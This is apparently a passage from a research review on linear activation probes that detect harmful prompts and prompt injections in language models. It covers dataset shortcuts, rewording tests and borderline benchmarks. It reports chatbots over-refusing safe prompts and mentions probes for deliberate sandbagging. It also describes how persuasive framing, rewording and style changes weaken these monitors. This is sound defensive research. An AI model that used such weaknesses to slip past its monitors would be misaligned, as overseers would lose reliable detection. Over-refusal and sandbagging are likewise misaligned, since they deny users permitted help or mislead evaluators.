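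That a classifier can identify datasets doesn't mean that the harm probe does so. To look for a connection, Fomin found the 16 directions u₁, …, u₁₆ that best distinguish the datasets and removed them from every activation:

x′ = x − (x · u₁)u₁ − … − (x · u₁₆)u₁₆

A probe fitted to x′ did slightly worse on new datasets, losing 1.75 percentage points overall, though it should have done better if these directions carried only information about style. Removing 16 random directions changed almost nothing. Scores on individual datasets changed much more, rising by 21.4 points on LLMail and falling by 34.4 on InjecAgent. Fomin also found that 9.2% of the harm probe's own weight vector lies within the 16 directions, compared with 16/4,096, or about 0.4%, expected by chance.

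The two signals therefore overlap, but some overlap was inevitable because most datasets are entirely malicious or entirely benign, so knowing whether a prompt is malicious helps to identify its dataset. Even a perfect harm detector would use a direction that helps distinguish these datasets. The experiment shows why nobody can simply delete the dataset information, but it doesn't measure how much of the harm probe's accuracy depends on that information.

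Fomin's other approach was to look for individual features that are useful only because of a particular dataset. Suppose a feature has weight w in a probe trained on everything and weight w₋ᵢ in a probe trained without dataset i. Its retention is the smallest ratio between the two:

r = minimum over i of (w₋ᵢ / w)

A feature with r close to 1 keeps nearly all its weight whichever dataset is left out. If r is close to zero or negative, the feature's apparent link to harm depended on a single dataset. One feature kept only 3% of its weight without a dataset called jayavibhav, even though it was far more common in malicious prompts than in benign ones.

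By this measure, with a cut-off of r = 0.5, 14 of the 50 most heavily weighted features were shortcuts. The share ranges from 14% at a cut-off of 0.3 to 56% at 0.7. But when Fomin removed all 14, the average held-out AUC went from 0.867 to 0.866. If these features had been causing the errors, removing them should have helped. Other features apparently carry much the same information, and Fomin doesn't claim that the shortcuts cause the gap.

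Nor did standard remedies help much. Fomin tried seven:

- Adversarial training, which penalises a network if a second classifier can tell the datasets apart from its internal representation, gained 0.4 points, with large swings on individual datasets.
- Removing the 16 directions lost 1.75 points.
- Four ways of reweighting or rebalancing the training examples changed the result by between −1.0 and 0.
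- Setting 22 shortcut features to zero on Gemma-3-27B gained 0.7 points.

The tuning was not exhaustive, so a better-tuned version of one of these might work. A small neural network, though more flexible than a linear probe, did not solve the problem either. Its pooled held-out AUC on the Llama activations was 0.841, compared with 0.912 for the linear probe.

Most of the gap seems to come from moving to a new dataset, even when the training data includes others of the same general type. A probe might also fail on a kind of attack, such as stealing a password, hijacking an email assistant or asking for bomb-making instructions, because its training data contained nothing similar. To check, Fomin held out entire categories instead of single datasets, and pooled AUC fell by only another 2.8 points. If unfamiliar kinds of attack were the main problem, it should have fallen further.

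Plain harmful requests were the exception. Accuracy on AdvBench and HarmBench was 71.1% when only the tested dataset was left out of training and 44.6% when both were left out. The two are more similar in activation space than datasets from different sources usually are. AdvBench's 90.8% is therefore partly due to HarmBench being in the training data, and a filter may do worse on a style of request unlike any it was trained on.

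Work on detecting deception, a related problem, suggests that choosing which directions to keep may be better than choosing which to remove. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained probes to detect deception in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They split the activations into principal components, the directions along which the training data vary most, and found that probes using a small subset of these did almost as well on new datasets as probes trained directly on those datasets. Finding the right subset without using the new data is harder. They used a language model to compare the highest- and lowest-scoring examples on each component and judge whether the contrast looked like a general sign of deception. This closed 78% of the gap to the ideal result on one dataset and 25% on another. Detecting deception is a different task, so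 the method may or may not help with harmful prompts.

### Two conflicting results on HarmBench

Two other studies tested probes on HarmBench after training them on a single pair of datasets, and came to what look like opposite conclusions.

| | Wang and colleagues | Llorente-Saguer |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful training prompts | BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions | 100 from AdvBench |
| Benign training prompts | Alpaca | 100 from Alpaca |
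| Models | 7, with 4 to 72 billion parameters | 12, with 0.5 to 1.3 billion |
| Activation | Last token, last layer | Maximum over tokens, layer chosen on separate prompts |
| Result on HarmBench | 0% to 30.5% caught | AUC of 0.961 against Alpaca |

Wang and colleagues' probes did almost as badly on AdvBench, catching between 0.4% and 43.4% of its prompts. Larger models didn't help. After training on BeaverTailsEval, the probe caught 29.0% of HarmBench on the 8-billion-parameter Llama and 13.0% on the 70-billion-parameter one. By contrast, Llorente-Saguer's AUC on HarmBench was at least 0.943 on all 12 models.

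The most obvious difference is the measure. Wang and colleagues report the share of prompts above a fixed threshold, and a probe can miss every HarmBench prompt at that threshold yet still rank nearly all of them above the Alpaca prompts. Thresholds do travel badly. Tsatsos found that one set on one dataset did not transfer to another, and in *When Benchmarks Lie* the best threshold for a held-out dataset ranged from 0.01 to 0.73. (The 0.01 is less strange than it looks. One of the datasets it applies to is BIPIA, where 95% of prompts are malicious and flagging nearly everything is a good strategy.)

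Threshold problems probably don't explain the whole difference. David and Fomin held out HarmBench and measured AUCs on it of 0.81 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.85 for Gemma-4-12B and 0.89 for Qwen3.5-9B. The Llama result is much better than one would guess from the 42.8% that Fomin's probe caught on the same model, so the threshold accounts for a good deal of the difference. But an AUC of 0.81 is still well below 0.961. Wang and colleagues don't report AUC, so their results don't show how well their probes ranked HarmBench prompts.

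The choice of harmful training data is another strong candidate explanation. BeaverTailsEval and ForbiddenQuestions consist of questions, while AdvBench, HarmBench and Alpaca consist mostly of instructions. A probe trained on harmful questions and benign instructions can separate the two by detecting questions. It would then label AdvBench and HarmBench prompts benign, because they are phrased like Alpaca's, and flag some of Dolly, which includes many innocent questions. Wang and colleagues' results fit this pattern. Their probes flagged between 4.8% and 20.8% of Dolly, and on four of the seven models the probe trained on ForbiddenQuestions flagged a larger share of Dolly than of either HarmBench or AdvBench.

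Llorente-Saguer's training data has no such shortcut, since both classes are instructions. This transfer was also easier, because AdvBench is very similar to HarmBench, as Fomin's category experiment showed. The benign side was easier still, because the test and training prompts both came from Alpaca, so a probe could have done well just by recognising Alpaca. That can't fully explain the result, though, because the average AUC was higher, at 0.979, when the benign prompts came from XSTest, which the probe had never seen.

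Punctuation could have had a large effect in either study. Llorente-Saguer removed it from the end of every prompt, so the probe couldn't rely on AdvBench's full stops, which no HarmBench prompt has. Wang and colleagues don't mention removing punctuation. If they left it in and read the prompt's own last token, that token would often have been a question mark in the harmful training data and hardly ever in Alpaca. That would help explain why even their first-layer probes separated the training sources so well.

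The choice of layer matters less. Wang and colleagues trained probes on the first, middle and last layers of three models, and they caught 23% to 46% of AdvBench. Chat training also made little difference, as probes on base models caught 33% to 47%. Model size probably doesn't explain Llorente-Saguer's better result either, because probes on versions of Qwen3.5 with up to 9 billion parameters had an AUC of 0.98 to 0.99 on the full evaluation set.

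The position at which the probe reads the prompt matters more. On Llama-3.1-8B, Fomin's last-layer probe caught 42.8% of HarmBench prompts when it read at the end of the user's message and 65.0% when it read four tokens later, at the end of the chat template. David and colleagues found a similar improvement, from 43.0% with a single token to 65.5% when they averaged the last 16 tokens. Neither change is a general fix, and moving to the end of the template reduced the share of LLMail attacks caught from 71.4% to 29.1%.

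Finally, not all the studies used the same HarmBench prompts. Llorente-Saguer used the 200 standard behaviours. Wang and colleagues probably did too, since all their HarmBench percentages are multiples of 0.5, as they would be with 200 prompts. Fomin used all 400 text behaviours, which also include requests for copyrighted text and requests accompanied by background material. A request for song lyrics has little in common with the attacks in the rest of Fomin's collection. The 42.8% amounts to 171 prompts, so it is arithmetically possible that the probe caught most of the standard behaviours and missed nearly all the rest. Fomin's published results don't give separate figures for the standard behaviours and the others.

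This last difference may help explain why Fomin's result is lower than Llorente-Saguer's, but not why Wang and colleagues' is. The threshold and the training data seem the most likely reasons for Wang and colleagues' lower result, and punctuation is a plausible third. No one has tested any of the three directly. To test them, it would be enough to train Wang and colleagues' classifier on AdvBench and Alpaca, with and without final punctuation, and report both AUC and the share caught on the 200 standard behaviours. Running Llorente-Saguer's method on ForbiddenQuestions would be a complementary check on the same explanations.

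### Asking the model to classify the prompt first

The models themselves reliably recognise these requests. When Wang and colleagues asked three of them whether each prompt was safe, they classified 96.5% to 99.5% of HarmBench correctly and made no errors on Dolly. A probe might therefore do better if it read the activations after the model had been asked to judge the prompt's safety.

David and Fomin tested this with the short instruction they append to the user's message. The extra step takes little compute because the model reuses its stored calculations for the prompt. The model discards the added text before it answers, so the reply to the user doesn't change. They held out each dataset in turn and compared several versions of the added text to see which part mattered. The table shows the average change in AUC, in points, over nine datasets with malicious prompts.

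| Added text | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unrelated fact about the ocean | −0.14 | +0.07 | +1.29 |
| A request to read the message carefully | −0.44 | +0.76 | +0.61 |
| Classify the message by grammar | +2.00 | +0.85 | +2.33 |
| Classify the message by length | −1.56 | +1.22 | +3.09 |
| Classify the message as A or B | +3.61 | +1.18 | +2.71 |
| Classify the message as malicious or benign | +3.82 | +0.59 | +3.23 |

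Surprisingly, the "A or B" instruction, which doesn't define the letters, improved the ranking on Llama and Gemma about as much as naming the real classes did. On Llama, HarmBench's AUC rose from 0.81 to 0.90 with the meaningless labels and to 0.91 with the real ones. David and Fomin conclude that the improvement comes from the request to classify, not from the stated criterion. But the length instruction lowered AUC on Llama, which doesn't fit that conclusion very well. With only nine datasets, differences of a point or two between instructions may be noise.

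The criterion matters much more at a strict threshold. With 1% of benign prompts flagged, the malicious-or-benign instruction raised the average share of attacks caught on Llama by 19.6 percentage points, while the A-or-B instruction lowered it by 8.4. The difference was clearest on HarmBench, where the probe caught 24.2% of attacks with no added text, 44.8% with the malicious-or-benign instruction and 4.5% with the A-or-B instruction. The two instructions gave nearly the same AUC, so a developer who compared them by AUC alone could easily choose the wrong one.

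Some of the benefit may come from having the probe read at a fixed piece of text instead of at whatever the user typed last. In *Latent Undertow*, adding about 30 tokens of neutral text raised a linear probe's accuracy on held-out datasets from 77.5% to 81.5%, and the share of attacks caught at a 1% false-positive rate from 38.9% to 47.2%. But in David and Fomin's experiment, also on Llama-3.1-8B, the neutral request to read carefully lowered the share caught by 9.1 points. The studies used different datasets and different wording, and it is hard to tell which difference explains the opposite results.

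It is still unclear why a classification request helps. David and Fomin computed a separate harm direction for each source of attacks in Gemma. These directions were nearly perpendicular without any added text (an average cosine of 0.18) but nearly aligned with a classification instruction (0.90), which would explain why a probe trained on some sources then works better on others. However, a direction averaged over the other sources transferred about equally well after any added text, including the fact about the ocean. In Llama, this averaged direction already transferred well without added text (an AUC of 0.93, compared with 0.74 in Gemma), yet Llama's probe gained the most from the malicious-or-benign instruction. Better alignment between sources may explain the improvement in Gemma, but the improvement in Llama must have another cause.

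## Experiments that change the wording of prompts

A new dataset usually differs from the training data in topic, phrasing, length and punctuation at once, so a probe's low score on it doesn't show which difference caused the errors. Some researchers have instead edited individual prompts, changing one property and keeping the others as constant as they could.

### Replacing harmful content with harmless content

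Wang and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to make harmful prompts harmless by replacing each dangerous term with a harmless word that looks or sounds similar, while keeping the grammar and the number of words. For example, "How to make a bomb" becomes "How to make a bread". They also suggested "lauder clothes" as a replacement for "launder money", so some of the rewritten prompts probably aren't correct English.

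They trained probes as before, with Alpaca or Dolly as the benign class and one of four harmful datasets as the harmful class, and tested each probe on the cleaned version of its harmful dataset. Every cleaned prompt counts as benign, so accuracy is the share of prompts that the probe classified as benign. It ranged from 8.0% to 37.0% across three models, so the probes flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless requests.

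"Accuracy" means something else for the original prompts. It seems to be the share of correct answers on a held-out mixture of harmful and benign prompts, and it ranged from 98.6% to 100%. On HarmBench, 98.6% fits 138 correct answers out of 140, and 140 is a fifth of the combined 200 harmful and 500 benign prompts. One caption in the paper describes accuracy on the cleaned prompts as high, which is true only if accuracy there means the share of prompts that the probes flagged.

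The test was harder for the probes than it looks. One of the scores on cleaned HarmBench prompts is 24.5%, or 49 out of 200. A 20% split holds back only 40 harmful prompts, and no score out of 40 equals 24.5%. Wang and colleagues seem to have cleaned the whole dataset, including the training prompts. If so, most of the cleaned prompts were slightly edited copies of prompts the probe had been trained to flag.

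The lowest scores, 8.0% to 18.0%, came from the JailbreakBench dataset and may also be due to mislabeled training data. JailbreakBench contains 100 harmful requests and 100 benign ones on matching topics. One probe scored 13.5%, which is possible with 200 prompts but not with 100, so the training data may have included all 200 under the label "malicious". In that case, harmless requests in this style were labeled as harmful.

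The type of classifier made little difference. On Gemma-3-4b-it, a support vector machine, logistic regression and a small neural network each classified only about 23% to 30% of the cleaned prompts as benign.

### Rephrasing the prompts

Wang and colleagues then asked GPT-4o to rewrite the cleaned prompts, keeping their meaning but changing the instructional phrases and sentence structures. The table shows the percentage of prompts that probes trained with Alpaca classified as benign.

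| Model | AdvBench, cleaned | AdvBench, cleaned and rephrased | HarmBench, cleaned | HarmBench, cleaned and rephrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4b-it | 24.4 | 82.7 | 24.5 | 90.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 20.6 | 96.0 | 21.0 | 98.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 26.4 | 99.8 | 36.5 | 100.0 |

The content was harmless both times, so the wording must explain the change. Wang and colleagues conclude that probes mainly learn instructional patterns and trigger words. They infer the role of trigger words from false alarms on XSTest.

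Wang and colleagues report results for harmless prompts in both original and new wording, but for harmful prompts only in the original wording. Without results for rephrased harmful prompts, we can't tell whether the probes detected that the rephrased prompts were harmless or would classify any prompt as harmless if it isn't phrased like AdvBench. GPT-4o's rewrites may also have sounded like Alpaca, which an earlier OpenAI model wrote.

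*Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) studies honesty rather than toxicity, but it shows how much rewording prompts could matter. A direction meant to capture honesty had an AUC of at least 0.9997 on questions worded like the training data. On reworded versions of 106 held-out questions, its AUC fell to between 0.52 and 0.59. Substituting words lowered the AUC about as much as restructuring whole sentences.

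For harmful requests, simple rewording seems to do much less damage. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, collected 1,712 reworded harmful prompts and 536 benign ones and tested detectors on 15 chat models. One of the detectors was Latent Guard, which compares a prompt's activation h at each layer with the average harmful activation m⁺ and the average harmless activation m⁻ from training:

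score = average over layers of [cos(h, m⁺) − cos(h, m⁻)]

Putting harmful requests into slang, dialect, technical terms or question form lowered Latent Guard's AUC by about 0.08 when it had 100 training examples per class, but by only 0.02 when it had 2,000. Adding a persuasive justification to the request lowered AUC much more, by 0.10 to 0.37 depending on the model, and the drop persisted with more training data. This changes more than the phrasing of the request, because the justification adds a lot of respectable-sounding text.

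### Removing telltale words

Deleting the most predictive words is another way to test whether probes rely on vocabulary. *The Illusion of Intent* reports that this lowered the AUC of linear probes from 1.0 to below 0.10 across several models.

With an AUC below 0.10, the probe ranked the classes backwards, scoring a random harmful prompt below a random benign one more than 90% of the time. The activations still separated the classes well, because reversing the sign of every weight would raise the AUC above 0.90. If the signal had disappeared, the AUC would have been about 0.5.

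Deleting words also removes content, so we should expect some drop. "How do I build a" followed by a gap is no longer an obviously harmful request, and even a perfect harm detector should give it a lower score. But the lost content would only explain a fall towards 0.5 and wouldn't explain a reversal.

One possible explanation is that other features of harmful prompts had negative weights, which the telltale words had outweighed. Suppose those words add 4 to a harmful prompt's score, the rest of the prompt adds −2, and a typical benign prompt scores −1. Deleting the words lowers the harmful prompt's score from 2 to −2, which moves it from above the benign prompt to below it. Alternatively, deletion may have left the harmful prompts short and ungrammatical, and the probe may give such text low scores regardless of topic. Deleting the same number of unimportant words from each prompt would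 be a simple test of this.

By contrast, *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* describes a case where the signal did disappear. It covers probes for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), sycophancy and bias, and finds that filtering out text that gives the behaviour away lowered AUC by 8 to 38 points. The researchers also trained models to behave in these ways without mentioning it. On those models, the AUC for bias was 0.58, compared with 0.74 on unfiltered text. For sandbagging, it dropped from 0.89 to 0.51, which is so close to chance that reversing the probe's weights would gain nothing.

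### Whether the data or the representation is at fault

Wang and colleagues take their results as evidence that the model's internal representations reflect structure more than meaning. But none of their benign training prompts matched the style of the harmful ones, so training did not require the probes to distinguish a harmful request from a harmless one in the same style.

A toy model shows how this can produce their results even if the activations represent harm perfectly. Suppose an activation has two numbers, where the first is 3 for AdvBench's style and 0 for Alpaca's, and the second is 1 for harmful content and 0 for harmless content. AdvBench prompts sit at (3, 1) and Alpaca prompts at (0, 0). A support vector machine trained on these two groups gives weights proportional to (3, 1). With weights of exactly (3, 1), the cut-off halfway between the groups is a weighted sum of 5. If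 the benign training data also includes cleaned AdvBench prompts, at (3, 0), the widest gap between harmful and benign prompts lies along the second number alone, so the weights become (0, 1) and the cut-off becomes 0.5.

| Prompt | Activation | Trained without cleaned prompts | Trained with cleaned prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | (3, 1) | 10, flagged | 1, flagged |
| Cleaned AdvBench | (3, 0) | 9, flagged | 0, passed |
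| Alpaca | (0, 0) | 0, passed | 0, passed |
| Harmful, in Alpaca's style | (0, 1) | 1, passed | 1, flagged |

The probe trained without cleaned prompts flags harmless requests written in AdvBench's style and misses harmful ones written in Alpaca's, much as the real probes do. Adding the cleaned prompts to the training data corrects both errors, even though the activations haven't changed.

In this example, the first probe still scores every AdvBench prompt (10) above its cleaned copy (9). A probe can therefore rank the prompts perfectly and still raise many false alarms on the cleaned ones. Wang and colleagues report only decisions at a threshold. Real probes rank such pairs less well. Schwarz fitted probes to AdvBench and Alpaca and tested them on pairs of prompts that shared a topic and had a similar form but requested different actions. According to Mishra and colleagues, the AUC was between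 0.59 and 0.69, so the harmful action affected the ranking only weakly.

Some of the evidence that the representation itself fails to separate harmful from harmless prompts has the same weakness as the cleaning test. Wang and colleagues plotted the activations along the directions in which they vary most, and found that harmful prompts and their cleaned copies clustered together. In the toy model, such a plot would mostly show style, because style varies three times as much as harm. *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025) argues that harmless prompts that models wrongly refuse overlap with malicious prompts in the model's representation. But the classifier used to show this was trained only on ordinary benign and malicious prompts, so the overlap may exist only along the direction it learned.

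*Intent Laundering* (2026) independently finds that widely used safety datasets keep repeating unrealistic "triggering cues". Some are alarming in any context, such as "commit suicide", while others are suspicious because of the request around them, such as "without getting caught". A probe trained on these datasets can easily learn to detect the cues instead of harm.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the models' comprehension isn't the limitation, since the same models classify nearly all of the harmful prompts correctly when asked. But a model can do further computation when it answers a question, so the information may not yet be available to a linear probe at the last token of the prompt. David and Fomin kept the training prompts fixed and changed only the text that followed them. A request to classify the prompt raised held-out AUC by up to about 4 points, so at least a small part of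 the problem lay in the activations the probe was given.

The layer can matter too. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) describes a control that runs a harm probe on two harmless collections of text. A probe that detected only harm would have an AUC of 0.5 on this control. A probe at a middle layer scored 0.79, compared with 0.93 for separating harmful prompts from benign ones in the same benchmark. A probe at an early layer scored higher on the control (0.87) than on harm (0.64). Both probes responded to differences unrelated to harm, but the early layer may also have contained too little information about harm for better training data to help much.

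An experiment to separate the two explanations would keep the model, layer and classifier of Wang and colleagues and change only the training data:

1. Add cleaned prompts to the benign class and rephrased harmful prompts to the harmful class.
2. Test the probe on all four combinations of content and wording, using datasets and sentence patterns that are absent from training.
3. Train a text-only classifier on the same prompts, to see whether the activations add anything.

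If the errors mostly disappeared, the activations must have contained the information all along, and the original training data caused the errors. If the errors persisted at every layer, even with non-linear probes, the representation would be the more likely cause. Wang and colleagues did not run this experiment, but several studies from 2026 describe similar ones.

### Training on harmless prompts that look harmful

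Kale and Vishwanath's work on prompt injection offers the cleanest comparison. They also tested their two kinds of harmless training examples separately, keeping the classifier and layer fixed. The table shows the percentage of "clean twins" (the same moment in the conversation without the injection) and "look-alikes" (a harmless notice in the attack's formatting) that the probes wrongly flagged. Each figure is the median over six models, in applications that the training data covered.

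| Training data | Clean twins flagged | Look-alikes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 57 | 96 |
| With clean twins | 22 | 89 |
| With look-alikes | 37 | 12 |
| With both | 16 | 9 |

Each addition mostly fixed the error it was designed for. Matching harmless examples to attacks mattered more than the amount of extra data. When the same number of harmless moments came from other points in the conversations, the probe still flagged 45% of the harmless twins.

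A text-only classifier made the same kind of mistake, flagging 81% of look-alikes when trained on the standard data but 4% when trained with the same added examples. That classifier never uses a model's activations, so its errors must have come from the training data. The same is probably true of most of the probe's errors on look-alikes.

Kale and Vishwanath also put harmless notices into two other attack formats, for which the training data contained attacks but no harmless examples. The improved probe still flagged 49% of these notices, down from 92%. It also caught only 58% of plain-text attacks in applications it had not been trained on, compared with 95% for the standard probe. Part of that loss came from the decision threshold, because the improved probe ranked those attacks above their clean counterparts more reliably than the standard probe did, with an AUC of 0.85 instead of 0.78.

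For harmful requests, *The Illusion of Intent* proposes a similar method called Contrastive Intent Probing, which trains on pairs of prompts that share vocabulary but differ in intent. A simple way to use such pairs is to average Llorente-Saguer's objective, which subtracts a benign prompt's activation from a harmful one's, over matched pairs only. Whatever the two prompts share then cancels. In the toy model, (3, 1) − (3, 0) = (0, 1), which is the harm signal alone.

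*The Illusion of Intent* reports that its method substantially outperforms standard probes on pairs of prompts that share vocabulary. This is weak evidence about performance on other prompts, because the result comes from what the paper calls a preliminary pilot study and the method was designed for the kind of prompt tested.

Mishra and colleagues ran a much larger test. Their training sets included harmless requests that sound harmful and harmful requests that don't, with 100, 500 or 2,000 examples per class. Their reworded test prompts included 300 harmless requests wrapped in jailbreak tactics and 236 Alpaca instructions with one or two words changed to sound violent or criminal, the reverse of what Wang and colleagues did. With 2,000 examples per class, a linear probe at the last token of the request had a median AUC of 0.809 on the reworded prompts, compared with at least 0.998 on new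 prompts from the training sources.

A classifier trained on the same examples reached 0.794 using sentence embeddings (vectors from a small separate model that summarise a text's meaning), so most of that performance didn't require the chat models' activations. The probe's clearest advantage was on harmful requests with a persuasive justification, where its AUC was 0.11 higher. The better training data had removed the loss that such framing causes for Latent Guard, which suggests that the activations contain some information about harm that simpler readings of the text don't capture.

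Latent Guard itself hardly benefited, going from 0.63 with 100 examples per class to 0.65 with 2,000. This may be because it relies on class averages, as the toy model illustrates. If half the benign prompts are Alpaca's and half are cleaned AdvBench prompts, their average is (1.5, 0), and the difference between the class means is (1.5, 1), which still gives more weight to style than to harm. A cleaned prompt scores 4.5, above the cut-off of about 3.9 halfway between the means, so the detector still flags it. Hard benign examples therefore help most when the fitting method can adjust the boundary around them.

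Even the linear probe raised fewer false alarms on one kind of prompt but more on another. Mishra and colleagues set its threshold so that it flagged as many of the alarming-sounding Alpaca prompts as the chat model refused. On those prompts, the probe then caught far more harmful requests than the model refused, but it also flagged 59% of the harmless requests that used jailbreak tactics, while the models refused only 4% of them.

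Developers already use this kind of training data. Kramár and colleagues, for example, include security conversations that resemble multi-turn attacks but never become malicious. How well it works depends on whether the examples resemble the harmless prompts that users will send. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) tested this with two fine-tuned prompt-injection detectors, which are full text classifiers rather than probes. Adding 419 benign prompts with security-related language to the training data removed false alarms on similar, template-like prompts, but not on 872 prompts from outside sources. Across four amounts of added data and five random seeds, no combination brought false alarms on the outside prompts down to 10% while keeping F1 on the main test at 95% or more.

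## Tests on borderline prompts

Researchers mostly use two public collections, XSTest and OR-Bench, to test whether a probe can tell harmful requests from harmless ones with similar wording. Both contain many borderline prompts, where the wording suggests the wrong label or careful people disagree about the right one. For example, a question about killing a Python process contains a violent word, but anyone who programs can easily tell that it is harmless. Other prompts in these collections are hard even for people to label, which limits how accurate any classifier can be on them.

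### Two collections of borderline prompts

Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *XSTest*, wrote 250 safe prompts by hand to catch chatbots that refuse too much. Meta's Llama 2, with its original system prompt, fully refused 38% of them and partly refused another 21.6%. Each prompt is a single English question that shares vocabulary with unsafe ones. There are 25 prompts for each of ten types:

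- words with a second, harmless meaning ("Where can I buy a can of coke?")
- figures of speech, such as killing time
- harmless targets ("What's the best way to gut a fish?")
- harmless settings, such as video games
- definitions
- historical events
- real discrimination against nonsensical groups
- nonsensical discrimination against real groups
- details of public figures and places
- private details of fictional characters

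Röttger and colleagues then made small edits to turn these into 200 unsafe prompts, for example by changing "kill a Python process" to "kill a person". There are only 200 because the two discrimination types share one set of unsafe counterparts, as do the two privacy types. They wrote each prompt to be clearly safe or clearly unsafe and labeled it accordingly. Their annotators agreed in 93.8% to 98.4% of cases on whether a model's reply was a refusal, but this is not evidence about the prompt labels. *CourtGuard* predicts that judging XSTest by a different safety policy would change very few labels, with most of the disagreement in a narrow band of safe but sensitive prompts.

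Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *OR-Bench*, automated the process to get far more prompts:

1. Mixtral 8x7B, a language model with few safety restrictions, writes about 2,000 toxic requests in each of ten categories, such as privacy, self-harm and violence.
2. The same model rewrites each request into five new ones that should sound harmful but be safe to answer.
3. Three other models (GPT-4-turbo, Llama-3-70b and Gemini-1.5-pro) vote on whether each rewrite is safe.
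4. If they reject a prompt, a model without safety moderation answers it, and the moderators judge the answer. If the answer is safe, the prompt counts as safe after all.

This process produced 80,000 safe prompts, and the rejected rewrites became a toxic set. Both classes therefore come from the same writer and the same method, which removes most of the differences in style that help a probe tell AdvBench from Alpaca. The fourth step is weak because a model can give a harmless answer to a harmful question if it misunderstands the question or knows too little to answer it harmfully.

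Most tests use a "hard" subset of 1,319 safe prompts that at least three large chat models refused. Llama-3-8B, which Cui and colleagues don't list among the models used to select the hard prompts, refused 69.3% of them but only 6.8% of the full collection of 80,000. A false-alarm rate on the hard subset is therefore closer to a worst case than to what ordinary users would experience.

### Probes trained on XSTest

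Tsatsos trained probes on XSTest prompts, using four base models. To keep a probe from learning which alarming words were harmless in which setting, Tsatsos divided the prompts into eight groups, each containing a safe type and its unsafe counterparts, then trained each probe on seven groups and tested it on the eighth. Tsatsos chose the layer using only the seven training groups, holding out each in turn and picking the layer that worked best on the held-out groups.

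For the second test, Tsatsos trained each probe on all 450 XSTest prompts and ran it on three other sets: OR-Bench's 1,319 hard prompts, its 655 toxic prompts and 500 ordinary instructions from Alpaca. The OR-Bench AUC in the table compares the toxic prompts with the hard ones. The last three columns show the share of each set that scored above zero, the probe's default threshold.

| Base model | XSTest AUC | OR-Bench AUC | Toxic flagged | Hard flagged | Alpaca flagged |
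|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.747 | 67% | 29% | 3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.669 | 59% | 35% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.702 | 70% | 42% | 3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.840 | 81% | 29% | 0% |
| Best text-only classifier | 0.728 | 0.640 | | | |

On XSTest, the probes used more than vocabulary. The best text-only classifier counted sequences of three to five characters. Classifiers that counted words reached only 0.68, and prompt length alone was no better than guessing (0.508). The probe beat the best text classifier in all eight groups on all four models. This consistency is stronger evidence than the error bars, which are too narrow because any two rounds share six of their seven training groups. Still, a character counter trained on at most 400 prompts has no information about English beyond those prompts. If they never mention weeds, it can't learn that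 killing weeds is acceptable, whereas a language model has been trained on many texts that mention them.

On OR-Bench, most of that advantage disappeared. The probe on Llama-3.1-8B was only 0.03 ahead of the text classifier, and their 95% intervals overlap. Only the probe on the largest model kept a clear lead, which was 0.20, about the same as on XSTest.

Much of the difficulty comes from the choice of benign prompts. When Tsatsos compared the same toxic prompts with Alpaca instead of the hard prompts, the AUC was between 0.944 and 0.998. The probes easily detect that a request touches on a sensitive subject and rarely flag one that doesn't, but they are much worse at separating acceptable requests on sensitive subjects from unacceptable ones. A developer who tested the Llama probe only against Alpaca would see almost no false alarms, yet the probe would flag about a third of harmless requests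 that sound dangerous.

The probes' overall accuracy was poor. Without Alpaca, 67% of the test prompts are benign, so a filter that flagged nothing would be 67% accurate. Based on the table, the four probes were about 70%, 63%, 62% and 74% accurate, so two of them did worse than no filter. The Llama probe flagged about 460 benign prompts and only about 390 toxic ones. These results depend on the mix of prompts, and hard prompts are presumably much rarer in real traffic.

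The toxic prompts were also less blunt than the probes' training prompts. XSTest's unsafe questions are usually direct, like the one about killing a person. OR-Bench instructed Mixtral to avoid words such as "illegal" and "malicious" when rewriting prompts, so the rejected rewrites tend to be euphemistic. One toxic example asks how to gain followers in ways "that go against community guidelines". A probe trained on XSTest probably would not give that prompt a high score.

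A chat model of the same size did much better on these prompts. Cui and colleagues report that Llama-3.1-8B refused 31% of the hard prompts and 91% of the toxic ones. The probe on the base version of that model flagged 35% and 59%. To put both on one scale, suppose that the scores of the two classes form bell curves of equal width. Their separation d′ and the AUC are then

d′ = Φ⁻¹(TPR) − Φ⁻¹(FPR)

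AUC = Φ(d′ / √2)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts a distance from the mean into a probability. The formula gives an AUC of 0.67 for the probe, which matches the measured value, and about 0.90 for the chat model's refusals. The comparison favours the chat model somewhat, because Llama-3-70b, from the same developer, helped to set the labels. The chat model also had extensive safety training, while the probe had 450 examples. But when Tsatsos trained a new XSTest probe on the chat version of Llama, its AUC on OR-Bench was still only 0.752, so moving to the chat model doesn't close the gap for a probe with so little training data.

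### Choosing a threshold on XSTest

Tsatsos also set the threshold to catch 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts. On OR-Bench, this threshold caught only 19%, 22%, 22% and 34% of the toxic prompts. Tsatsos concludes that scores don't carry over between datasets, because OR-Bench's toxic prompts get lower scores than XSTest's unsafe ones.

Overfitting probably accounts for part of the drop. The new threshold must be above zero, because it caught far fewer toxic prompts than a threshold of zero did. But it was meant to catch 90% of unsafe prompts, and on prompts outside the training data, a probe with an AUC of 0.9 would normally need a threshold below zero to do that. If the scores of toxic and benign prompts formed two equal bell curves with zero halfway between them, a threshold of zero would catch only about 82% of the toxic prompts.

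A threshold above zero makes sense if Tsatsos computed it from the same 450 prompts used to train the probe. A probe can fit its training prompts almost perfectly, so even the lowest-scoring tenth of the unsafe ones may score far above zero. New prompts get less extreme scores, even when they come from the same source. A threshold set on held-out XSTest prompts would have been lower and would have caught more of the unsafe prompts in OR-Bench, but it would also have caused more false alarms. How much of the drop would remain is unknown.

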